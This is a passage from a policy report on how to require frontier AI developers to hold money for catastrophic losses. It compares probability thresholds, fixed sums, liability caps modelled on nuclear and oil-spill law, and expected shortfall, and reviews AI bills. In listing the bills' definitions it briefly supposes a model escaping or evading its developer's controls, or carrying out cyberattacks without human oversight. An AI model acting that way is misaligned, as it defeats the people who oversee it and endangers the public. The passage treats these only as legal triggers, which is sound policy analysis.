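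The method can rank developers in the wrong order. Suppose one company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss and no chance of anything worse. Another has a 0.4% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss and no chance of anything smaller. The first company imposes an expected loss of $10 million a year on third parties and must be able to cover $1 billion. The second imposes an expected loss of $4 billion a year but doesn't have to cover anything, because its chance of causing any loss is below the threshold.

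This could also distort a developer's choice of safeguards. Suppose the invented developer adopts a safeguard that cuts the chance of its $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.3%, but makes the $1,000 billion accident ten times as likely, at 0.1%. This might happen if the safeguard stopped most small failures but let the rare remaining ones spread further. The chance of any accident would fall from 1.1% to 0.49%, so the required amount would drop from $1 billion to zero. A company that wanted to minimise its insurance bill would therefore adopt the safeguard, even though the expected loss would rise eightfold, to just over $1 billion a year.

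Shavell's judgment-proof company had no reason to make a disaster smaller when it could not pay for it either way. A probability threshold leaves that problem unsolved for every loss beyond the quantile, because reducing such a loss would lower neither the required amount nor the premium for it.

### A small change can move the amount by billions

The required amount can also be far too sensitive. Suppose experts put the chance of the $20 billion accident at 0.48% instead of 0.09%, with the other accidents unchanged. Adding the 0.01% chance of the worst accident gives a 0.49% chance of losing more than $1 billion. This is within the 0.5% limit, so the developer needs $1 billion.

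Now suppose the experts raise their estimate from 0.48% to 0.50%. The chance of losing more than $1 billion becomes 0.51%, which is over the limit, so the required amount rises from $1 billion to $20 billion. The expected loss rises by only $4 million, from $206 million to $210 million.

Nobody could reliably tell those two probabilities apart. Accident records alone would have to cover about half a million years to show the difference. The developer would have billions of dollars at stake, which would give it a strong incentive to hire experts to argue for 0.48%. A regulator under pressure might find their argument hard to resist, especially if its own estimate came from a single afternoon of panel discussion.

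The launch rules are less vulnerable to this because losses rise one casualty at a time. Moving from 12 casualties to 13 adds $3.75 million, and the exceedance curve usually falls in many small steps. The jumps are larger when possible losses are far apart, as they would be if an AI regulator worked from a short list of disasters. The regulator could draw a smooth curve between the listed losses, but the amount would then depend on the curve it chose.

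### Splitting a company can make the requirement disappear

Suppose a developer runs two separate businesses, each with a 0.4% chance a year of causing a $20 billion loss. If the two accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996², or about 0.8%. That is above 0.5%, so the developer needs $20 billion. (It does not need $40 billion, because the chance of both accidents in one year is only 0.0016%.)

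If the developer puts each business in its own subsidiary, each subsidiary has a 0.4% chance of causing a loss, which is below the threshold, so the required amount falls from $20 billion to zero. The businesses are as dangerous as before, and third parties still face an expected loss of $160 million a year.

A measure is subadditive if combining two risks never requires more money than the two would require separately. Value at risk is not subadditive in general, so a company can sometimes lower the required amount by splitting a risk, as the two subsidiaries show. It could also split the licence period. A 0.6% chance of a $20 billion loss in a year would require $20 billion under an annual licence, but two six-month licences with a 0.3% chance each would require nothing.

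Regulators can close some of these gaps. Solvency II imposes requirements on insurance groups as well as on each company in them. The launch rules tie the required amount to the launch, and the federal regulations in the eCFR require the insurance to protect the licence holder, its customer and their contractors, so dividing the work among more companies does not reduce the amount. An AI regulator could add together the risks of all companies under common ownership and could itself set how long a licence lasts.

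That would not deal with companies that really are separate. If ten unrelated developers each had an independent 0.4% chance of causing a $20 billion loss in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 4%, yet none would need any insurance. The launch regime has a similar problem because its threshold applies to each launch. A company that launches 100 times a year, with a one-in-ten-million chance of exceeding the insured amount each time, has roughly a one-in-100,000 chance of exceeding it during the year. That is still very small, but risks just below a 0.5% threshold add up to a substantial probability much faster.

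### At one in ten million, the cap decides

A regulator could respond by using a stricter threshold. At the FAA's one in ten million, the second company in the earlier comparison would no longer escape the requirement, and the invented developer would need $1 trillion of cover. But no insurer would sell that much, so a regulator copying the launch rules would apply the $500 million cap, which is 0.05% of the calculated amount.

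The calculation would then have almost no effect on the amount required. Any developer with more than a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a $500 million loss would need the same $500 million, whether its worst accident would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. A safer developer would get no reduction unless it could show that it had almost no chance of causing a loss that large. If the regulator also copied the market limit, the requirement could fall to between $25 million and $50 million, which CSIS gives as the specialist AI market's ceiling for one company.

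In the launch industry, the same combination works because the one-in-ten-million losses are usually far below the $500 million cap. The FAA can therefore set a lower requirement for a small rocket in a remote area than for a large one near a town. An AI regulator could vary the requirement in this way only for developers whose extreme losses were also below the cap. For the others, the requirement would be a fixed sum, as it is explicitly under nuclear liability laws.

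### The case for using it anyway

Some of these faults also bring advantages. A quantile does not depend on how bad the worst accidents would be, so regulators can set one even when experts disagree about that. If half of a panel thought the invented developer's worst accident would cost $1,000 billion and the other half thought $10,000 billion, the whole panel would still agree on a 99.5% requirement of $1 billion. A developer would also have less to gain from disputing the most speculative figures, unless its total risk was close to the threshold. A quantile also exists for every loss distribution, including those with tails so heavy that the average loss is infinite.

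A probability threshold is also easy to explain. A legislature can tell the public that the money will be enough with a probability of at least 99.5%, and people can argue about whether that is high enough. With enough companies and years, someone can check the claim by counting how often losses exceed the required amounts. That is realistic for a thousand insurers, but much less so for frontier AI developers. If five developers each had a 0.5% chance per year of a loss above their required amount, such a loss would occur once every 40 years on average. A regulator could therefore wait decades without learning whether its estimates were any good. A later section discusses whether it can make useful estimates before then.

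The strongest defence of setting the amount by probability comes from the structure of the launch regime. Congress meant companies to insure reasonably likely losses, up to the maximum probable loss, rather than the worst possible accident. The government would take over above that amount, so that the industry could compete with foreign rivals whose governments offered similar help. On that view, the quantile marks where private cover ends, and it ignores the size of losses beyond that point by design. This defence depends on money being available for losses above the threshold. For launches, Congress may decline to pay, and frontier AI has no such federal arrangement.

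## What happens when the law fixes a sum or a cap?

A legislature that distrusts estimates of rare disasters can write a dollar figure into the law instead. Congress did this for nuclear power and oil spills, and American AI bills now contain such figures. But a figure's effect depends heavily on what it limits.

Suppose the invented developer has $10 billion and causes its $20 billion accident. Under a severity cap of $500 million, it had to arrange only $500 million of insurance in advance, but it still owes the full $20 billion. Victims collect $500 million from the insurer and $10 billion from the developer, if it still has the money, leaving $9.5 billion unpaid. Under a liability cap of $500 million, victims collect $500 million and can claim no more, and the developer keeps its $10 billion. A severity trigger of $1 billion determines only whether a law applies to the accident and doesn't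 require anyone to set money aside.

The Price-Anderson Act, which has governed liability for nuclear accidents in the United States since 1957, sets the amount of financial protection an operator must have and the cap on liability at the same figure.

### How reactor operators share the cost of an accident

Each site with a large reactor must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A site with three reactors needs no more than a site with one. The premium for a single-reactor site averaged about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.

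If an accident costs more than $500 million, every reactor operator in the country owes an equal share of the excess for each large reactor it owns, up to about $158 million per reactor. The operators pay nothing towards this layer until an accident happens, so lawyers call the payments retrospective premiums or assessments. The scheme covers 95 reactors, including a closed one in California, and could raise about $15 billion. If that is not enough, each operator can owe another 5%, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion, including the site's own insurance.

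Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurers pay $500 million, and the remaining $9.5 billion is divided among 95 reactors, at $100 million each. The operator whose reactor failed pays the same amount per reactor as every other operator. The money might arrive slowly, because no operator has to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. At that rate, paying $100 million would take just over four years, and paying the full $158 million would take more than six.

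Operators owe nothing above the $16.3 billion. Congress has committed to consider whether victims need more, but it would have to approve any payment, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. A launch company, by contrast, becomes liable again once the government's layer runs out.

In exchange for the cap, operators must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not face years of argument over who was careless. Victims also have a claim on the whole industry's money, not just one utility's. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States all exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them. Insurers are now adding AI exclusions to business policies, but no comparable scheme pays the claims they exclude.

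### Sums based on what insurers could sell

This calculation doesn't use any estimate of the damage an accident could do. The site's own cover depends on how much insurance the market offers. It was $140 million in 1979 and rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, according to Morgan Lewis (2023). Congress set the maximum assessment in the statute ($95.8 million per reactor in the text on OpenJurist), and the NRC adjusts it for inflation every five years. The total is the assessment multiplied by the number of reactors, plus the insurers' limit.

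So the amount available to victims depends on how many reactors are in the scheme. Each reactor that leaves reduces it by about $166 million, although an accident at any of the others would be just as expensive as before. Congress asks the NRC to review the scheme from time to time. The NRC's 2021 report to Congress covered the state of knowledge about nuclear safety, as well as the availability of private insurance and the burden that higher assessments would place on operators.

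The act varies the sum with local danger only for reactors under 100 megawatts. A formula based on the reactor's capacity and the local population density sets the required amount between $4.5 million and $74 million, and the federal government pays above that up to a total of $560 million. The rules can therefore require less insurance for a larger plant. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. Under the rules as the Congressional Research Service described them in February 2025, one policy of up to $74 million would cover all six, and their operator would owe no assessments. A plant with a single 100-megawatt reactor, less than a quarter of the size, would need $500 million of insurance and would have to contribute to the cost of accidents at other plants. The NRC has been studying whether to require more for small reactors.

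The scheme's most severe test so far was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who left the area, reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, roughly half of the cover available when the accident happened.

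This is good evidence that compulsory insurance can pay people quickly after a moderate accident, but only weak evidence about a severe one. No American nuclear accident has exceeded the site's own insurance, so the operators have never had to pay an assessment and Congress has never had to decide whether to add more money.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation at the same time, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The Service calculates that a similar accident in the United States would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because operators could owe a separate assessment for each of the three reactors. Victims would be at least $42 billion short. If a single reactor had done the same damage, the limit would be $16.3 billion and victims could count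 on recovering only 18% of their losses.

### Deepwater Horizon

American oil spill law also uses fixed sums. A large ship generally needs a certificate of financial responsibility from the Coast Guard, which shows that its owner can pay up to the ship's liability limit. Operators of offshore wells have to give similar proof, but the amount they must show is capped at $150 million.

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started an 87-day spill from BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico. Federal law then capped the operator's liability for economic damage at $75 million, although clean-up costs had no limit and the cap did not apply to gross negligence. BP said it would not use the cap, and within two months agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. In 2018, the company estimated its total cost, including clean-up and fines, at about $65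 billion, which is more than 400 times the most an operator has to prove it can pay.

Fishermen and hotel owners got their money because BP was one of the richest companies in the world and was under heavy political pressure to pay. A small company could have drilled the same well with the same $150 million in proof of financial responsibility, and the spill would have bankrupted it. Compensation for victims of an AI accident would likewise depend on which developer had caused it.

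### A nuclear-style rule for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear scheme to frontier AI. The adapted scheme would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout leaves the exact definition open, but suggests it might use a dollar threshold, particular technical failures, the type of weapon involved or damage to critical infrastructure.

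For these events, the developer would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Its liability would also be exclusive, so the companies that run the data centres or build products on the model would owe nothing. Exclusive liability would reduce litigation and prevent one accident from producing claims on the insurance policies of dozens of companies at once, which would use up the insurers' capacity. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance for it.

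Besides the judgment-proof problem, Trout gives what economists call the winner's curse as a reason for compulsory insurance. The most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the risks, because they spend less on precautions and release their models sooner. Insurance premiums make them pay something for the risk now, whatever they think of it. Compulsion also prevents only the most dangerous developers from buying cover, which would drive up its price. Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers and fund safety research, because they would have to pool their money to offer the cover and would not be competing with each other.

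Trout sets out two conditions for the cap but does not fix its amount. The cap should be well above what developers could pay from their own resources, because otherwise it would only reduce what victims receive. But a cap much greater than about $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, and would lead them to do less.

These conditions were compatible in 2024 but no longer are for the largest developers. Anthropic has roughly $211 billion, so a $200 billion cap would be slightly below what it could pay. A cap well above its means would far exceed the level at which Trout expects further increases to stop helping. A pool of insurers might sell more cover than specialist AI insurers do now, but the nuclear pool, after almost 70 years of experience, sells $500 million of cover per site, or 0.25% of $200 billion. Trout leaves strictly uninsurable risks to government schemes,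 and almost the whole $200 billion might be strictly uninsurable.

Trout offers no data for the claim about $200 billion, and one reason to doubt it is that a developer that reduced a possible loss from $1 trillion to $500 billion would still owe $200 billion under that cap. Compulsory insurance is supposed to close this same gap in incentives. Trout may still be right that a higher cap would mostly reduce activity. He considers that a drawback because he thinks frontier AI benefits people who do not pay for it, but someone who thought developers were already doing too much would consider it an advantage.

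### Laws that begin at 50 deaths or $1 billion

Most of the dollar figures in American AI bills are severity triggers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, current bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Although the figures are very similar, the bills attach very different consequences to them.

California's SB 53 uses the trigger to identify the risks that a developer must plan for. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack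 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses nearly the same definition.

Anthropic recommended California's definition in its policy framework in June 2026, and has since been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act. In that bill, the trigger would limit the government's power to stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. No other federal agency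 could suspend a model. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes the text as an early, private draft.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. This is slightly overstated, because the developer would still have to test its models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. But the government could not use the bill to block the model. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The harm from these incidents would therefore not have met a trigger at this level, though the bill also covers imminent harm.

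The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, uses a similar figure to create liability in its model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. Under the bill, a developer would owe damages without proof of fault if its model caused 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage could accumulate over 12 months to reach these totals, so many small accidents could trigger liability as well as one large one. Every frontier developer that had contributed to the model could owe the full amount, and a developer that released its model's weights for anyone to use would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

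The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), usually called SB 3444, would have let developers avoid liability for harm above a fixed threshold. It covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. A developer would not have been liable for such harm if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to a *Wired* report reproduced by Miller (2026) in *It's just a bill*, and the Illinois reporter Cutinello called it the company's initiative. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" in a statement to Fortune (2026).

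| Text | Severity trigger | What happens when it is met |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The developer must plan for the risk and publish its plan |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The Department of Commerce can ask a judge to halt the model |
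| Future of Life Institute's model bill | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion in property damage, or disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer owes damages without proof of fault |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not passed) | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage | The developer owes nothing if it published the required documents and was not reckless |

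Under the Illinois bill, a developer could have owed less for a larger accident. Suppose a model whose developer was careless but not reckless carries out a cyberattack that does $900 million of damage. Victims can sue the developer for negligence and may recover the full amount. If the attack continues and the damage reaches the bill's $1 billion threshold, the developer may owe nothing. A developer that deliberately let the attack continue would lose its protection, but the bill would still have given developers much less reason to prepare for accidents that could reach the threshold. All three accidents on the invented developer's list do at least $1 billion of damage, so its expected liability could fall from $128 million a year to zero.

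On May 22, 2026, the Illinois Senate sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed a different AI safety law, SB 315, in July. That law does not let individuals sue for harm either, according to the Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*.

The Future of Life Institute's bill instead makes claims easier to win once an accident is severe enough. People hurt in an accident with 99 deaths might still have to prove negligence, while victims of a slightly worse one would not. The bill doesn't cap liability, but it doesn't require developers to carry insurance either. If a developer with $100 million caused a $20 billion disaster, its victims would easily win their case but collect only half a percent of their losses.

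None of these texts requires a developer to have money available for third parties. A financial-responsibility rule could still use one of their definitions to identify the accidents that a developer's cover must pay for. It should not use their $1 billion figure as the required amount of cover, because that is the size of the smallest accident that counts as a catastrophe. A developer with exactly $1 billion of cover would have too little for every accident above California's property-damage threshold.

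### The same sum for every developer

The main advantage of a fixed sum is that a legislature can set it without knowing any probabilities. It also makes the risk easier to insure. If the law requires $500 million of cover, the hypothetical developer's insurer has a 1.1% chance of paying $500 million in a given year, so its average annual payout is $5.5 million. That average is the same whether the worst accident would cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion, so the insurer doesn't have to estimate that cost, which is the question experts disagree on most.

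A fixed sum lets the legislature avoid estimating how often accidents will happen, but the insurer still has to. At $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, nuclear insurers would lose money if a single-reactor site had a full claim more than about once in 450 years, even before their expenses. They can base that price on decades of reactor experience, while an AI insurer would have much less experience to use.

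Safer developers could benefit somewhat through lower premiums. If a developer halved its chance of having any accident, its insurer's expected payment would fall from $5.5 million to $2.75 million, and a competitive premium would fall with it. But if the developer reduced the damage from its $1,000 billion accident to $1 billion, the expected loss to the public would fall by almost $100 million a year, while the insurer's expected payment, the premium and the required amount would all stay the same.

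In the nuclear scheme, every operator owes the same assessment per reactor, regardless of how safe it is. An operator that causes a $10 billion accident at a single-reactor plant pays $100 million of it, or 1%. It also loses the reactor, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. An AI developer, however, might be able to withdraw a dangerous model and release another. Equal shares also give operators a reason to watch each other. Trout reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body, once showed a utility's board the warnings that the company had not heeded, and that the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs as a result.

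A fixed sum also burdens small companies more than large ones. A $500 million requirement is about 0.24% of Anthropic's $211 billion, so the company could meet it from its own cash without changing anything it does. A new developer with $200 million would need insurance, and at present it could buy only a tenth of the required sum or less. The rule might therefore keep out small competitors while leaving the largest developers, whose models reach the most people, unaffected.

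Fixed sums also lose value over time. Adjustments for inflation roughly doubled the government's share of launch losses between 1989 and 2017, but the launch companies' cap stayed at $500 million. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the revenue and spending thresholds that determine which developers it covers, partly to account for inflation, but not the $1 billion damage threshold that defines a catastrophe. California's law requires an annual review of which models and developers it should cover, but that review does not include the $1 billion threshold.

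For AI, inflation is probably a smaller problem than growth in use and capability. A nuclear plant has roughly the same capacity 30 years after it opens, while a developer's model might have ten times as many users within a year or two, and the next model might be able to do far more damage. The nuclear total at least grows when someone builds another reactor. A sum fixed for AI would need a similar link to the amount of computing or the number of users, or the legislature would have to keep changing it.

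### Is a liability cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson argue that its liability cap is a subsidy for nuclear power. Operators avoid part of the cost of their worst possible accidents, and victims or taxpayers bear it instead. Operators therefore pay less for insurance, and nuclear electricity looks cheaper relative to its competitors than it is. The subsidy requires no government spending, because it consists of a risk that other people carry without being paid.

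The usual defense of a cap is that victims lose nothing by it. A utility that owed $90 billion would go bankrupt long before it paid, so the part of the claim that the cap removes was already worthless. In Japan, for example, the law put no limit on what the operator of Fukushima owed, and the government still had to provide money because the company could not pay.

How far this is true depends on how rich the company is. The table gives the average amount the invented developer would pay its victims each year, ignoring insurance, with and without a $500 million liability cap.

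| Developer's own assets | Average payment without a cap | Average payment with the cap | What the cap saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | $0 |
| $10 billion | $20 million | $5.5 million | $14.5 million |
| $211 billion | $49.1 million | $5.5 million | $43.6 million |
| Enough to pay for anything | $128 million | $5.5 million | $122.5 million |

The reply is entirely right for a company with $0.5 billion, because the cap removes claims that the company could never have paid. For a company with $211 billion, critics who count the whole $122.5 million as a subsidy exaggerate, since $78.9 million of it would have been uncollectable even without a cap. But without the cap, victims would have received the other $43.6 million on average. A cap set when developers had few assets becomes a larger subsidy as they grow richer, and Anthropic's growth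 shows how quickly that can happen.

The nuclear industry's behaviour is also evidence that the cap is valuable. According to the Congressional Research Service, the industry still regards the liability limits as a precondition for building any new reactor in the United States. It would have little reason to insist on them if they removed only worthless claims. The industry may insist on the limits partly because they also protect reactor manufacturers, which can have large businesses outside nuclear power to lose.

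Supporters of Price-Anderson argue more convincingly that the act gives victims assured money in exchange for the cap. This exchange can work for AI too. Suppose the invented developer has $10 billion of assets, and the law sets both the liability cap and the compulsory insurance at $20 billion. Its victims would receive $30 million a year on average, compared with $20 million if they depended on the company's own assets. If the developer had $211 billion of assets, however, the same law would reduce the victims' average from $49.1 million to $30 million. Trout's proposal relies on the same exchange, with a cap well above what developers could pay. The Illinois bill offered victims no such exchange, because it removed their claims without requiring any insurance.

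Insurance also may not require a liability cap, because an insurer can limit its own exposure by writing a maximum into the policy. Motorists buy policies with such limits and remain liable for anything above them. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a liability cap, but that follows only if the developer has to insure its whole liability. A legislature could instead require $20 billion of cover, if anyone would provide it, and leave the developer liable for the rest.

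Supporters of a cap could answer that investors will not finance a company whose liability has no limit. Congress accepted that argument for nuclear power in 1957. Investors bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 without such a cap, although shareholders cannot lose more than they invest, and some may have expected the government to help after a disaster.

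## Does averaging the worst losses deal better with the tail?

Neither a fixed sum nor a probability threshold changes when a developer's worst accident becomes twice as costly. Financial regulators had a similar problem because for years they set capital requirements by a quantile. Some have since moved to expected shortfall.

### Four conditions for a measure of risk

The theoretical case against the quantile came from Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*. They proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Applied to a required amount, the properties are:

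- If one developer's losses are at least as large as another's whatever happens, its required amount is at least as large too.
- Adding a certain loss of $1 billion raises the amount by $1 billion.
- Doubling every possible loss doubles the amount.
- The measure is subadditive, so splitting a business never lowers the total amount.

The quantile has the first three properties but lacks the fourth, so the developer with two subsidiaries could escape its requirement by splitting. Under expected shortfall for the worst 0.5%, splitting would raise its requirement from about $20 billion to $32 billion.

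Requiring a risk measure to be coherent rules out the quantile but leaves more than one alternative. The expected loss and the loss in the worst scenario are both coherent measures, and for the invented developer they are $128 million and $1,000 billion.

Artzner and colleagues also showed that every coherent measure can be calculated from a set of scenarios, each of which assigns different probabilities to the same outcomes. The regulator calculates the expected loss under each scenario and takes the highest. For expected shortfall at 0.5%, the scenarios are all those in which no outcome is more than 200 times as likely as in the original estimate. For the invented developer, the scenario with the highest expected loss raises the probability of the $1,000 billion accident from 0.01% to 2% and that of the $20 billion accident from 0.09% to 18%, and gives the remaining 80% to the $1 billion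 accident. The expected loss is then $20 billion + $3.6 billion + $0.8 billion, or $24.4 billion, as before.

The figure therefore allows for experts who have underestimated the dangers by a large factor, but not for a disaster they left off the list, because multiplying zero by 200 still gives zero.

Subadditivity also has a drawback. *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* (2008) argues that it can let a merger increase the risk of running short of money. Suppose two developers each have an independent 0.5% chance a year of causing a $20 billion loss. Each must have $20 billion, so victims are always paid. If the developers merge, the new company must have only $20.1 billion. The risk increases slightly, because about once in 40,000 years the company would cause both accidents and fall $19.9 billion short. If one flaw would cause both accidents, the company must have the full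 $40 billion, but only if the regulator knows about the flaw.

### Swiss insurers and international banks

Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, has used expected shortfall for insurers since at least its circular on the solvency test (FINMA, 2008). According to FINMA's *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)*, an insurer models how the value of its assets and liabilities could change over one year, and its available capital must exceed the resulting target capital. The test averages the worst 1% of outcomes. For the invented developer, that average is $12.7 billion, compared with $1 billion at the European Union's 99.5% quantile.

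The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) later proposed replacing the 99% quantile for banks with expected shortfall at 97.5%, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The Committee, which drafts standards for banking supervisors in the main financial centres, was responding to the financial crisis, when banks held too little capital against their trading to absorb the losses. It concluded that the quantile failed to capture "tail risk" and had given banks an incentive to take more of it.

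The Committee expected the 97.5% expected shortfall to capture about as much risk as the 99% quantile, and to give generally more stable results, often with less sensitivity to extreme observations. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are nearly equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the average. But for the invented developer, the expected shortfall is $5.1 billion and the quantile is $1 billion, so a regulator who copied the Basel percentage expecting a small change would multiply the requirement by about five.

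FedFin, a firm that analyses financial regulation, reports that the Committee later adopted final standards that included the switch.

The 2013 proposal combined the average with other safeguards. Banks would calculate the average as if markets were in the most severe 12 months of stress in a record going back at least to 2005. A bank that lacked good data on a source of risk would have to add capital based on a stress scenario. The Committee doubted that banks' own models could handle securitised products, which had caused large losses in the crisis, so it required a standard formula for them. It also planned a crude check that compared a trading desk's capital with the size of its positions, without modelling risk. An AI regulator would have far less data than a bank, so these fallbacks may be a better guide for it than the expected-shortfall calculation.

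### What the average changes for the invented developer

The table applies both measures to the invented developer, including when it uses the safeguard that stops most small accidents but makes the worst one ten times as likely.

| Case | Expected loss per year | 99.5% quantile | Expected shortfall, worst 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | $128 million | $1 billion | $24.4 billion |
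| Worst accident twice as costly | $228 million | $1 billion | $44.4 billion |
| Worst accident half as costly | $78 million | $1 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Worst accident half as likely | $78 million | $1 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Safeguard that makes the worst accident ten times as likely | $1,021 million | $0 | $204 billion |
| $1 billion accident half as likely | $123 million | $1 billion | $24.4 billion |

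A requirement based on expected shortfall therefore falls when a developer makes its worst accident smaller or less likely. The dangerous safeguard, which removed the requirement under the probability threshold, now raises it more than eightfold. The requirement also changes gradually as experts' estimates change. The small change in estimates that moved the quantile from $1 billion to $20 billion would raise expected shortfall only from $39.2 billion to $39.6 billion.

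The last row shows a gap at the other end of the distribution. Halving the chance of the $1 billion accident saves the public $5 million a year on average but leaves the required amount unchanged, because there are still enough such accidents to fill the worst 0.5%. A developer's incentive to prevent them would have to come from ordinary liability or its insurer's prices.

How much the developer gains from preventing the worst accident depends on how it meets the requirement. Expected shortfall is the expected loss from the worst cases divided by 0.5%, so removing $1 of that expected loss lowers the required amount by $200. Halving the cost of the $1,000 billion accident saves the public $50 million a year and lowers the requirement by $10 billion. If the developer posts collateral at a yearly cost of half a cent per dollar, it also saves $50 million a year. At two cents per dollar, it saves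 $200 million, four times the public's gain. If it buys insurance at a fair price, its yearly premium falls by only about $6 million, because the insurer never pays more than the policy limit.

### When the average is infinite

The invented developer has a worst possible loss, so its average is finite. Statisticians often describe catastrophes with a Pareto tail instead, in which losses have no maximum and their probability falls at a steady rate. If q is the quantile that losses exceed with probability α, then for any larger loss x:

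P(X > x) = α × (q/x)ᵃ

The exponent a measures how heavy the tail is. A loss twice as large is a quarter as likely to be exceeded when a is 2, and half as likely when a is 1.

Expected shortfall is q, the smallest loss in the tail, plus the average amount by which tail losses exceed q. This average excess is the area under (q/x)ᵃ from q upwards, which is q/(a − 1) if a is greater than 1. Expected shortfall is then q × a/(a − 1).

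| Exponent a | Expected shortfall as a multiple of the quantile | Amount if the quantile is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | $1.5 billion |
| 2 | 2 | $2 billion |
| 1.2 | 6 | $6 billion |
| 1.1 | 11 | $11 billion |
| 1 or less | Infinite | No finite amount |

Lowering *a* from 2.1 to 2 barely changes the requirement, but lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 nearly doubles it. The quantile remains $1 billion throughout.

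A coin game called the St. Petersburg paradox shows how an average can be infinite. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each further toss is half as likely but pays twice as much, so each adds $1 to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite. The average over any real series of games is finite, but it tends to grow with the number of games, and is typically around $10 over 1,000 games and around $20 over a million. A regulator who averaged recorded disasters with such a tail would likewise get a finite answer that tended to grow as the record lengthened.

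*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) surveys disaster records in which such heavy tails are common. Researchers have estimated exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accident losses and cyber losses, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. A study of banks' operational losses, which come from causes such as fraud and failed systems, found exponents of 0.7 to 1.2 in eight business lines. Six were below 1, but only two by a statistically significant margin. In 2006, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin examined how infinite-mean operational losses would affect banks' risk management.

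These estimates come from limited records, and a small error in the exponent can move a model from a finite average to an infinite one. But they show that an infinite average is a practical problem for regulators. According to Chen and Wang, the Swiss test's default exponents for large damage losses range from 1 to 2, with exactly 1 for some aircraft insurance. Policy limits protect insurers from such losses but don't limit the harm to strangers.

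Very heavy tails also undermine the usual advice to spread risk. Suppose an insurer takes a tenth of each of ten independent risks instead of the whole of one. It now has ten chances of a very large loss, but each accident must be ten times as large to cost it the same amount. The probability of such a loss therefore changes by a factor of about 10 × 10⁻ᵃ, where a is the tail exponent. If a is 2, spreading the risk cuts the probability to a tenth, but if a is 0.7, it doubles the probability. Chen and Wang report a stronger theorem for independent Pareto losses with exponents of 1 or less, which is that spreading them increases the chance of exceeding any given amount, not just a very large one. The case for subadditivity rests on the belief that combining risks should not require more money, which is wrong for these losses.

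### Choosing a largest loss

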